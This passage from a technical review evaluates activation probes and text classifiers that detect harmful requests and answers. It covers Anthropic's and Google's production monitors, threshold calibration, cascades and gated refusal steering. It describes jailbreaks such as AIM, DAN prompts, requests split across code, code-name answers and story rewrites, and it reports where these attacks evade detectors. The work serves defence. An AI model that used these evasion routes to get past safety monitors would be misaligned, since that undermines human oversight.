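
Testing on the model's own mistakes makes sense for a backup to refusal, but it doesn't measure false alarms on ordinary messages. The results on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots, are more informative about false alarms, and much worse. Llama Guard 3 flagged 7% of the safe messages, while Latent Guard flagged 17% with Llama 3, 20% with Qwen2 and 65% with Llama 2. Latent Guard also caught fewer of the unsafe messages with Llama 3 (32%) and Qwen2 (34%) than Llama Guard 3 did (47%).

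The Llama 2 version gave the best results in the table above and also caught the most unsafe content in an OpenAI moderation dataset. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because Llama 2 represents different kinds of harm more similarly, so new kinds still fall near the harmful centroid. Given the false alarms on ToxicChat, a simpler explanation is that the Llama 2 version flags most unfamiliar text, harmful or not.

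On the moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version caught 20% to 51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. After Zhao and colleagues added a few examples from that dataset to the harmful centroid (they mention 50 texts with sexual content), it caught 83% to 95%. But they reported results only for harmful texts. The dataset is mostly statements and comments rather than requests, so the new centroid may partly represent that style. If it does, harmless comments would also set off the detector.

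### Probes against text monitors

Guan and colleagues ran a larger comparison, on answers instead of requests. They trained probes with mean, last-token, rolling and attention pooling on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B, using 20,000 exchanges from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels each answer as safe or unsafe. Half of the answers were safe, and all answers to a prompt went into the same split so that the probes couldn't score well by memorizing prompts.

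They compared these probes with two text monitors, language models that read the exchange as text. They fine-tuned one, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 20,000 exchanges. They used the other, Qwen3Guard, as released; it is a 4-billion-parameter safety classifier that can check an answer as it appears. The test answers came from Qwen2.5-32B itself under two jailbreaks, AIM (a role-play as an amoral character) and refusal suppression (instructions not to use the usual phrases of refusal).

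Each monitor first scored complete answers. It then scored the same kind of answer while the text was still being written, checking every 32 characters and raising an alarm as soon as the score crossed a threshold.

| Monitor | AUROC, complete answers | Harmful answers caught while growing | Median position of first alarm | Safe answers with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% of the way through | 8.1% |
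| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |

On complete answers, both text monitors beat every probe. The best probe scored 0.982 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.996, which means that the probe ranked a safe answer above a harmful one in 1.8% of pairs, compared with 0.4% for Qwen3Guard. These figures do not depend on a threshold.

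Accuracy on complete answers did not reliably predict performance on unfinished ones. The fine-tuned monitor nearly matched Qwen3Guard on complete answers, but it caught only 57.5% of the harmful ones while they were being generated and raised the most false alarms. Among the probes, the rolling rule worked best on unfinished answers. This may be because its score is the highest average so far, which can't fall as the answer grows, since a token's hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens. Frequent checks therefore raise no false alarms that a single check at the end, with the same threshold, wouldn't also raise. A mean or last-token score can rise above the threshold on an unfinished sentence and fall back below it once the sentence is complete.

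The rolling probe's low false-alarm rate rests on few cases. The streaming test had 172 safe answers, so the probe's 1.7% is three false alarms and Qwen3Guard's 5.8% is ten. All the answers, including the safe ones, were responses to jailbreak prompts, so they are weak evidence about ordinary conversation. An alarm counted as early may also come after the first harmful sentence, because Guan and colleagues measured its position relative to the length of the answer.

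### When probes are cheaper

The probes' main advantage is that they need little computation. Guan and colleagues estimate that the rolling probe adds about 4.5 million arithmetic operations per exchange and Qwen3Guard about 3.4 trillion, or roughly 760,000 times as many. But this ratio overstates what a developer would save. A model needs about two operations per parameter for every token it processes, so a 4-billion-parameter monitor adds about an eighth of the computation that a 32-billion-parameter chat model already uses. That saving is worthwhile at scale, but a developer who values accuracy may prefer to use the monitor anyway.

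The estimate also assumes that the chat model has already computed the hidden states the probe reads. If a different model wrote the answer, the developer has to run the whole exchange through the probe's model first. With a 32-billion-parameter model, this takes about eight times as much computation as running Qwen3Guard. A company that uses someone else's model through an interface that returns only text has to do this, because it can't read that model's hidden states.

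Accuracy also fell when Guan and colleagues replayed other models' answers through Qwen2.5-32B. On answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rolling probe reached an AUROC of 0.962, the mean probe 0.844, and Qwen3Guard 0.978. On answers from the Qwen3 reasoning model, the rolling probe fell to 0.887, while the fine-tuned text monitor reached 0.955. Only the probe had access to the model's reasoning in this second test.

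### Detectors that learn the wrong feature

A detector can score well by picking up something that merely accompanies harm in the data. Jailbreak templates are an obvious candidate, because most evaluations put only harmful requests inside them. Bosco and Srinivasan tested for this on Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, which passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. A detector they trained on plain prompts flagged 78% of harmless requests placed in a jailbreak template. When they added harmless requests in the template to the training data as negative examples, that rate fell to zero, and the detector still flagged all the harmful requests, with or without a template.

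The usual test would have missed this fault because only its harmful prompts use a template, so a detector that responds to the template looks like an excellent jailbreak detector. Exposing the fault requires also testing harmless requests in the same template, preferably with some templates that were not in the training data.

The remedy doesn't always work. In Zamba2, which combines attention with state-space layers, it fixed a detector that read the attention output but not one that read the state-space output. A template can also make harmful requests look harmless. In RWKV-6, a recurrent model, the detector flagged every plain harmful request but none of the same requests inside a DAN prompt. A second detector, which Bosco and Srinivasan had trained on Llama 3.1 and converted to work on RWKV-6, also missed every request inside the DAN prompt, so the cause is probably the template's effect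 on the hidden states and not one badly fitted probe. However, Chua and colleagues had found that DAN prompts kept a clear harm signal in Llama 3.1. A developer therefore has to repeat the test on each model, with both harmful and harmless requests in the template.

Phrasing causes a similar problem, which is why Kwon's probe gave unsafe XSTest prompts an average score of 0.49, compared with 0.97 for AdvBench prompts. After Kwon trained the probe on harmful prompts from several sources, it became more sensitive to unfamiliar harmful prompts, but it also flagged 64% of safe XSTest prompts, up from 12%. One likely reason is that the new sources added new styles only to the harmful examples. If all the training prompts in a certain style are harmful, the style itself becomes evidence of harm. Bosco and Srinivasan instead added harmless examples with the suspicious feature to their detector's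 training data.

A detector needs to be tested on both harmful and harmless prompts from a source it was not trained on. More AdvBench prompts would not have revealed Kwon's first problem, because only prompts from another source could show the drop in scores. A test set with only unsafe prompts would have made the retrained probe look like an improvement. In Falcon-Mamba, Bosco and Srinivasan's detector added no refusals on the safe XSTest prompts, but they had trained it on prompts of that kind. It flagged 21% of the prompts in the harder part of OR-Bench, another collection of harmless requests that sound harmful.

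A stricter way to train and test a probe is to use pairs that differ in little except harm. Bosco and Srinivasan filled sentence templates with either a harmful or a harmless action of about the same length. On these pairs, the probe had an AUROC of 0.99, while a classifier that used only surface features of the text had 0.54, close to chance, so wording alone doesn't explain the probe's success. But even with well-controlled wording, the probe is weaker on kinds of harm missing from its training data. When they left one category of XSTest prompts out of training and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.95 on average, and to 0.78 for the hardest category.

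A detector from another model can help a developer who has few labelled prompts for a new model. Bosco and Srinivasan ran the same prompts through Llama 3.1 and Falcon-Mamba and fitted a linear map from one model's hidden states to the other's. They used the map to transfer a harm direction computed from plentiful Llama data. On a category of harm that the Falcon-Mamba labels did not cover, the transferred direction caught 74% of the harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 63% for a direction computed from the few Falcon-Mamba labels alone. The transfer made no difference on categories that the labels did cover.

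## Setting the threshold and adding a second check

A detector produces a score, and the developer has to decide how high that score must be before the system acts. The usual method is to pick a target false positive rate, run the detector on harmless examples, and set the threshold so that only that share of them scores above it. With 10,000 harmless examples and a target of 1%, the threshold goes just below the 100th highest score. The developer then runs the detector on harmful examples to measure how many it catches at that threshold.

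### Why the realised rate misses the target

On new data, a monitor can flag several times the target share of safe answers. Guan and colleagues set thresholds for all their monitors on one set of answers and tested them on another. Each cell gives the share of safe test answers the monitor flagged, then the share of harmful ones it caught.

| Monitor | Target of 1% | Target of 5% |
|---|---|---|
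| Mean probe | 3.9% / 89.6% | 19.0% / 98.6% |
| Last-token probe | 2.5% / 73.7% | 10.4% / 95.4% |
| Rolling probe | 6.8% / 92.8% | 12.2% / 96.2% |
| Attention probe | 3.9% / 85.5% | 14.5% / 96.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% / 92.8% | 6.2% / 98.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 2.1% / 95.1% | 5.6% / 96.8% |

One cause is the size of the calibration set, which had only 51 safe answers. A threshold could flag none of them, one (2.0%) or two (3.9%), so no threshold gave exactly 1%. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among n harmless examples, so that it flags none of them. If the examples are independent and come from the same source as the later traffic, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds p is

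(1 − p)ⁿ

If 51 harmless examples produce no alarms, the true false-alarm rate has a 60% chance of exceeding 1% and a 13% chance of exceeding 3.9%. To reduce the chance of exceeding 1% to one in twenty, the developer needs about 300 harmless examples with no alarms. A target of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

The small sample can't be the whole explanation, because the text monitors used the same 51 answers and came much closer to the 5% target. They also separate safe answers from harmful ones more cleanly. Fewer safe answers probably score near the monitors' thresholds, so a slightly misplaced threshold has less effect.

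A large sample from a different source can also mislead. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) set one classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On the company's own traffic, it refused 0.038%. This error was harmless because it meant fewer refusals than intended, but a service for chemists would probably have seen more.

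A detector that checks an answer repeatedly raises an alarm if any one score crosses the threshold, so the developer has to calibrate the threshold on the highest score that each harmless answer reaches. Guan and colleagues did this for their tests on unfinished answers.

### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it used a detector with the mean probe's rates at the 1% target, the detector would raise 896 true alarms and 0.039 × 999,000 ≈ 38,961 false ones. Only about one alarm in 44 would be true. (The share of harmful requests is invented, and Guan and colleagues measured the probe's rates on answers to jailbreak prompts, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.)

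If the detector had met its 1% target and still caught 896 harmful requests, it would have raised 9,990 false alarms, and one alarm in 12 would be true. In general, the share of alarms that are true is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false positive rate. When π is small, false alarms dominate unless f is about as small as π. For half of the alarms to be true in this example, f would have to fall to 0.09%.

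Refusing every flagged request would therefore turn away nearly 39,000 harmless requests to stop 896 harmful ones. A cascade avoids most of these mistaken refusals by sending each flagged request to a slower, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to refuse it. We assume this second classifier confirms 95% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones.

| First stage | Requests sent on | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
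|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 89.6%, FPR 3.9% | 39,857 | 851 | 1,948 |
| Catches 89.6%, FPR 1% | 10,886 | 851 | 500 |
| Catches 98.6%, FPR 19.0% | 190,796 | 937 | 9,491 |

Given the probe's measured performance, the second stage cuts wrongful refusals from 38,961 to 1,948, or 0.2% of harmless requests. It also lets through 45 harmful requests that the probe flagged, in addition to the 104 that the probe missed.

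The cascade can't catch harmful requests that the first stage misses. But a false alarm in the first stage now uses some extra computation instead of causing a refusal, so the developer can set a lower threshold there. The last row uses the mean probe's rates at the 5% target. This setting stops 86 more harmful requests, but the second stage has to check 19% of all traffic and would need a stricter threshold of its own to keep wrongful refusals down.

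The assumed 5% also has to hold for harmless requests that the probe has already flagged. The second stage adds little if both stages tend to flag the same harmless requests, such as a chemistry student's question. A classifier that flags 5% of ordinary requests might flag 30% of the probe's false alarms, in which case the first row would show 11,688 wrongful refusals.

### Anthropic's text classifiers

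Anthropic's first published system of this kind classified text rather than hidden states. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one language model to check the request and another to check the answer as it was generated. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they called a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from it.

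Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a field. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody submitted an attack that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused many more requests than later versions. A different set of classifiers, which they considered practical, raised refusals on Anthropic's traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. They tested this set with automated attacks instead of human attackers, and the system refused over 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone.

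In later tests, attackers found two weaknesses in this design. They could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking text, such as computer code, and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in code names, which look innocent to a classifier that checks only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a single "exchange classifier" that checks the answer together with the request. It used 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so they looked for ways to avoid running it on every exchange.

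### Adding a probe over all layers

The first solution was a cascade of two text classifiers. A small one read all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a large one. The small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one. If the large one uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. The obvious way to save compute was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe, which needs much less.

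The probe reads every layer. At each token it joins the hidden states of all L layers into one long vector and computes a weighted sum:

zₜ = w·[hₜ⁽¹⁾; hₜ⁽²⁾; …; hₜ⁽ᴸ⁾] + b

During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged this score over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't make a harmless exchange look harmful:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. This takes less memory because the system stores only one number between tokens.

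The other change addresses a problem with the labels. Each training exchange has one label for the whole text, but the probe must judge the text while it is still growing. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to become harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards a probability of 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the training loss at each position by the probe's own score:

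loss = Σₜ aₜ · ℓ(y, z̄ₜ), with aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(z̄ᵤ/τ)

Here y is the label of the exchange, ℓ is the usual logistic regression loss, and τ is 1. The weights have the same form as in the harm-weighted pooling rule, but they apply to the training loss instead of the token scores. If three positions have average scores of −3, 0 and 3, their weights are 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%. In a harmful exchange, the probe can score the innocent opening at −3 with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the position that scores 3 receives nearly all the weight and a large penalty, which is appropriate because a single high score can stop the answer when the probe is in use.

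To compare the probe with text classifiers, the researchers used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks and set every detector to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The probe, trained on Claude Sonnet 4, beat the small text classifier and nearly matched the large one. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time when the probe used all layers, and more often when it used fewer. Removing either the smoothing or the weighted loss also made the probe worse. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, a problem that setting the threshold on general conversation doesn't reveal.

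### Combining the probe with a classifier

In the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The classifier does not decide alone. The system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the final threshold is 0. An exchange with a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 gets a combined score of 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25 and passes. If the probe score were 4 and the classifier score stayed the same, the exchange would not pass.

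Averaging helps only if the two detectors tend to be wrong about different exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on the attack data, the large text classifier's ranking of exchanges agreed less with the probe's ranking than with the small text classifier's. Combining the probe with the large classifier also lowered attack success more than combining the two text classifiers did. These results support the idea that hidden states hold information the text classifiers don't use.

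Two things limit this evidence. The researchers chose the weights for these comparisons using the test data, although equal weights did almost as well. They also measured the detectors' agreement on attempted jailbreaks, but the number of wrongful refusals depends on whether the detectors make the same mistakes on harmless requests.

The compute saving is easier to verify. The probe forwards about 5.5% of traffic, so average compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055 in the units used above, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. They also report a fortyfold reduction relative to running the exchange classifier on all traffic, but about a factor of five of that came from the earlier cascade, newer models and more efficient software.

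| System | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

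Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported by Sharma and colleagues, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals caused by an older set of classifiers. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, and their cascade without a probe had a rate of 0.036%, lower than the final system's. Adding the probe meant the safeguard needed much less compute, but it did not reduce refusals.

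The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. A million requests would produce about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. Some of those refusals would be correct, so 0.05% is not the false positive rate. The figure also covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a safeguard for all harmful requests would have to flag far more.

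The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the table suggests. A serious vulnerability here means an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. At the rate found for the older design, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding at most one would be about 12%. At the rate found for the cascade without a probe, that chance would be nearly one half. The attackers also faced partly different questions and rewards in the later rounds. The test does support the claim that people could not easily break the system that uses less compute. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

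### Google's probes for cyberattacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are harder to detect because security professionals also ask how an attack works or where a program is vulnerable, and because the requests share much of their vocabulary with ordinary programming. The probes read only what the user sends, not the answer.

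Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, rather than fixing a target rate of false alarms. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2, so one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests counted as much as ten points of missed attacks.

These weights make a large difference. With a weight of 1 for missed attacks, the selected probe flagged 0.21% of ordinary requests instead of 0.7%, but it missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%. The weights also affect whether the probe or a language model looks better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to classify the request, had a lower overall error than the probe with the main weights (2.21% against 2.64%) but a higher one with the other weights (0.94% against 0.88%). These differences are small and the uncertainty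 is considerable, so neither result shows which detector is better.

### Long inputs

The probes had to work on very long prompts, because Gemini accepts about a million tokens. Training on such prompts takes a lot of compute, so Kramár and colleagues trained mostly on short ones and tested on code collections that averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the harmful versions, they placed a request for an attack at the beginning, at the end, or just before the last piece of code.

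| Detector | Ordinary short requests flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

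Long prompts defeat the mean probe in the same way padding does. An attention probe can give the harmful tokens more weight, but its weights must still sum to 1. Suppose ten harmful tokens each get 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Together they hold 97% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 3% in a 900,000-token prompt.

Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one in ten million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 8.6% of the time. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax, one of the designs that took the highest single-token score, caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

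The selected probe compromises between the two approaches. A small neural network first transforms each token's hidden state. Ten attention heads, each with its own learned weights, then compute weighted averages within every window of ten tokens, and the probe uses the highest results. A harmful passage is therefore weighted only against nearby tokens, and a single odd token has less influence than it would under a plain maximum. The researchers also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best design it found did about as well and also relied on extreme scores.

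More training data could solve the same problem. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, but it cost 22 times as much to train. The new design is probably better for a developer who expects to retrain the probe often.

### Deferring only the uncertain cases

Google's cascade divides the work differently from Anthropic's, using two thresholds. The probe passes everything below the lower one and flags everything above the upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides only the cases in between. This saves computation on obvious attacks as well as on obviously harmless requests, but Gemini can't correct a false alarm that scores above the upper threshold.

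When the probe deferred about 8% of requests to Flash, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report settings that beat Flash at around one fiftieth of its cost. Deferring more requests eventually made the results worse, which suggests that the probe was right about some requests that Flash got wrong. However, the researchers chose the best settings using the test results, and most of the confidence intervals overlap.

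The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, though its training data contained only 41 such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't do much to stop attackers who adapt to the safeguard.

### Probes in deployed systems

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes against cyberattacks now running in public versions of Gemini. They don't report refusal or catch rates on live traffic, so their published error rates describe only the laboratory versions.

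OpenAI also added activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse when it released GPT-5.6, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). They work alongside refusal training, other classifiers and later review of suspicious use. NeuralTrust describes a system for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that is much like the one Cunningham and colleagues built, in which a probe screens all traffic and a language model checks the flagged conversations. The system covers cyberattacks but still allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. NeuralTrust sells AI security products and is describing another company's safeguards, so its account is weaker evidence than a statement from Anthropic would be.

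These accounts show that at least two large developers, and probably three, use probes in products. How well the probes work there is still unclear, because the developers reported the refusal rates and computing overhead themselves, and outsiders can't reproduce those figures without access to the traffic and the hidden states.

Outsiders have tested robustness more directly, at least for Anthropic's classifiers. Most of the attackers were independent participants in a paid programme, although Anthropic chose the questions and graded the answers with its own language models. Experts outside that programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote. They also thank the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various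 versions, but don't report what those groups found.

A well-calibrated detector can also fail because of the software around it. During the attacks on the 2025 prototype, an error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had flagged the text. Anthropic disclosed a larger gap in an August 2026 report on the risks of its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026.

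## Choosing what happens when the detector fires

A detector only flags harm, so the developer must decide what the system does next. The system can replace the answer with a fixed refusal or ask the model for a safe rewrite. It can also change the model's hidden states, either by adding a refusal vector or by strengthening any steering already in use. Replacing an answer requires only that the detector be correct, while steering also requires a vector that makes the model refuse without degrading its text, and such vectors are harder to find than good detectors.

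### Blocking and rewriting

Guan and colleagues compared ways to respond when the detector fires on Qwen2.5-14B. They first made the model safer with DPO and, separately, with flow-based steering, which moves hidden states along a learned path instead of adding one fixed vector. They then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca-Cleaned, a set of harmless instructions, without repeating DPO or refitting the steering. The rolling probe scored each finished answer, and a score above the threshold for a 5% target false positive rate triggered the response being tested.

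Blocking replaced the answer with a fixed refusal. For rewriting, the system generated a second answer after being instructed to act as a safety editor, treat the request and the first answer as untrusted text, and return a safe replacement. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the AIM and refusal-suppression jailbreaks.

| Model | Response to an alarm | ASR | Over-refusal |
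|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, before fine-tuning | None | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| | Blocking | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| | Rewriting | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| DPO, after fine-tuning | None | 50.0% | 10.8% |
| | Blocking | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| | Rewriting | 4.2% | 12.0% |
| Flow steering, before fine-tuning | None | 15.7% | 6.4% |
| | Blocking | 3.8% | 8.0% |
| Flow steering, after fine-tuning | None | 63.9% | 11.6% |
| | Blocking | 5.6% | 12.8% |

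Both responses restored most of the safety that the DPO model had lost. Rewriting caused slightly fewer refusals of harmless prompts than blocking (12.0% versus 12.4%), but the difference is one prompt out of 250.

Blocking stops every harmful answer that the detector flags, so

ASR after blocking = ASR before blocking × share of harmful answers that the detector misses

The probe missed about 8% of harmful answers (4.2/50.0) on the fine-tuned DPO model, compared with 36% (2.1/5.8) before fine-tuning. The 36% is based on few harmful answers, but it suggests that attacks that get past good refusal training are also harder to detect. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector's miss rate on one model holds for a safer one. Rewriting reached the same ASR as blocking, so nearly all the rewrites must have been safe.

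Rewriting worked less consistently across models than blocking did, probably because the model has to follow an editing instruction, which a small model may fail to do. Blocking avoids this problem because it returns the same fixed refusal whatever the model.

Guan and colleagues scored every finished exchange by replaying it through Qwen2.5-32B, the larger model on which they had trained the probe, so their results don't show that this safeguard would take little compute. They didn't test a probe trained on the 14-billion-parameter model itself.

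Blocking also works with a text monitor. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, the attack success rate for AIM fell from 18.5% to 2.2% with either the probe or Qwen3Guard. For refusal suppression, it fell from 9.6% to 3.5% with the probe and 1.6% with Qwen3Guard. Over-refusal stayed at 40.4% in every case. These results support checking answers, whether the detector reads the model's activations or its text.

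The system made each decision after the model had finished writing, so a user would see nothing until then. At 50 tokens per second, a 400-token answer takes eight seconds, and a rewrite of the same length adds eight more. A service that shows the answer as the model writes it avoids this wait, but the user may read some harmful text before the detector fires.

Guan and colleagues also tried regenerating flagged answers with stronger flow steering, but the results were uneven, and at some thresholds regeneration raised ASR. They saw the same inconsistency in other models, whereas blocking reduced ASR every time.

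### Adding a refusal vector only after an alarm

Adding a refusal vector r to every prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests as well. Detector-gated steering adds it only when the harm score s(h) exceeds a threshold θ:

h′ = h + αr, if s(h) > θ

h′ = h, otherwise

Here α is the steering strength. Only false alarms can affect the answers to harmless requests.

Bosco and Srinivasan tested this on Falcon-Mamba. When their probe fired on the prompt, they added the vector throughout the answer. The table gives the attack success rate for three kinds of jailbreak, followed by over-refusal.

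| Defence | Forced opening of the answer | Role-play | Fictional framing | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 12.0% |
| Vector added to every prompt | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 86.0% |
| Vector added after an alarm | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |

The gate kept the full benefit of steering and removed the extra refusals. But the over-refusal prompts resembled the detector's training data, so this was an easy test.

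They also found that the gate was no better overall than a fixed refusal triggered by the same detector. In principle, steering could be gentler on false alarms, since the model might still answer a harmless request despite the added vector. On the harder OR-Bench prompts this rarely happened. The steered model refused 46.3% of them, compared with 47.5% for the fixed refusal. (The detector flagged only 21%, so more than half of these refusals came from the model itself.)

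Steering can also fail even when the detector correctly flags a prompt. Role-play attacks still succeeded 30% of the time when the researchers added the vector to every prompt, so they succeeded because the vector was not enough to make the model refuse, not because the detector missed them. On Mistral-7B, the gate did not reduce the success of role-play attacks at all. A fixed refusal can't fail in this way, because the user never sees the model's answer.

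CAST, which Lee and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, uses a separate condition vector c to decide when to add the refusal vector:

h′ = h + αr, if sim(h, c) > θ

The function sim measures how closely the hidden state matches c, the vector representing the kind of prompt that should trigger a refusal. A separate vector causes the refusal, so a developer can change what triggers refusals without finding a new way to cause them.

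### A steering vector that depends on the prompt

With a threshold, the model receives either the full refusal vector or nothing. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, instead used a matrix Δ to compute the steering vector from the hidden state:

h′ = h + λΔh

The aim is for Δh to be close to zero on harmless prompts and close to r on harmful ones. Sheng and colleagues found Δ in three steps.

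1. They collected the hidden states of harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H_b and computed the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ. Eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero are directions in which harmless hidden states have almost no component. These directions form the columns of a matrix U.
2. They computed the projection P = UUᵀ, which keeps the part of a hidden state that lies along these directions and removes the rest. For the harmless training prompts, Ph is therefore close to zero.
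3. They set Δ = MP and chose M to minimise

‖MPH_m − R‖ + μ‖MP‖

where H_m contains the hidden states of harmful prompts and every column of R is r. The second term keeps the numbers in the matrix small to reduce overfitting. The problem has an exact formula for its solution, so this step requires no iterative training.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. Typical harmless states, such as (1, 0) and (5, 0), vary only in the first number, and a typical harmful state is (2, 4). The projection keeps only the second number. If the refusal vector r is (−4, 8) and we ignore the penalty on large numbers, the matrix adds (−1, 2) for every unit of the second number. So (5, 0) receives nothing and (2, 4) receives all of r. An unusual harmless prompt and a well-disguised harmful prompt, both at (3, 1), would each receive a quarter of r.

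Harmless prompts are only approximately protected from steering. The protection covers the directions found in the training prompts, so new kinds of harmless text could still receive some steering. Sheng and colleagues also treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero, even if they are not.

They tested the method on seven jailbreaks, each applied to 100 AdvBench requests. Each table cell lists percentages for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order.

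| Method | Attacks stopped | Safe XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 / 21 / 25 | 92 / 97 / 82 | 81 / 96 / 79 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100 / 100 / 99 | 4 / 72 / 6 | 65 / 1 / 0 |
| CAST | 81 / 67 / 73 | 90 / 94 / 76 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| AlphaSteer | 92 / 97 / 98 | 91 / 96 / 79 | 84 / 95 / 79 |

AlphaSteer stopped nearly as many attacks as constant steering, and the models stayed almost as useful as before. Sheng and colleagues did not test reasoning models or models much larger than these.

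With CAST, none of the three models solved any maths problems, although they answered nearly as many XSTest prompts as they did undefended. Sheng and colleagues attribute the maths failures to CAST's condition misclassifying the problems as harmful. A developer who included some maths among the harmless calibration examples would have noticed the misclassification, so the failures are weak evidence against conditional steering in general. But they show that an over-refusal test of alarming-sounding questions can miss false alarms on a whole category of ordinary requests.

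### Conflicting results and a newer method

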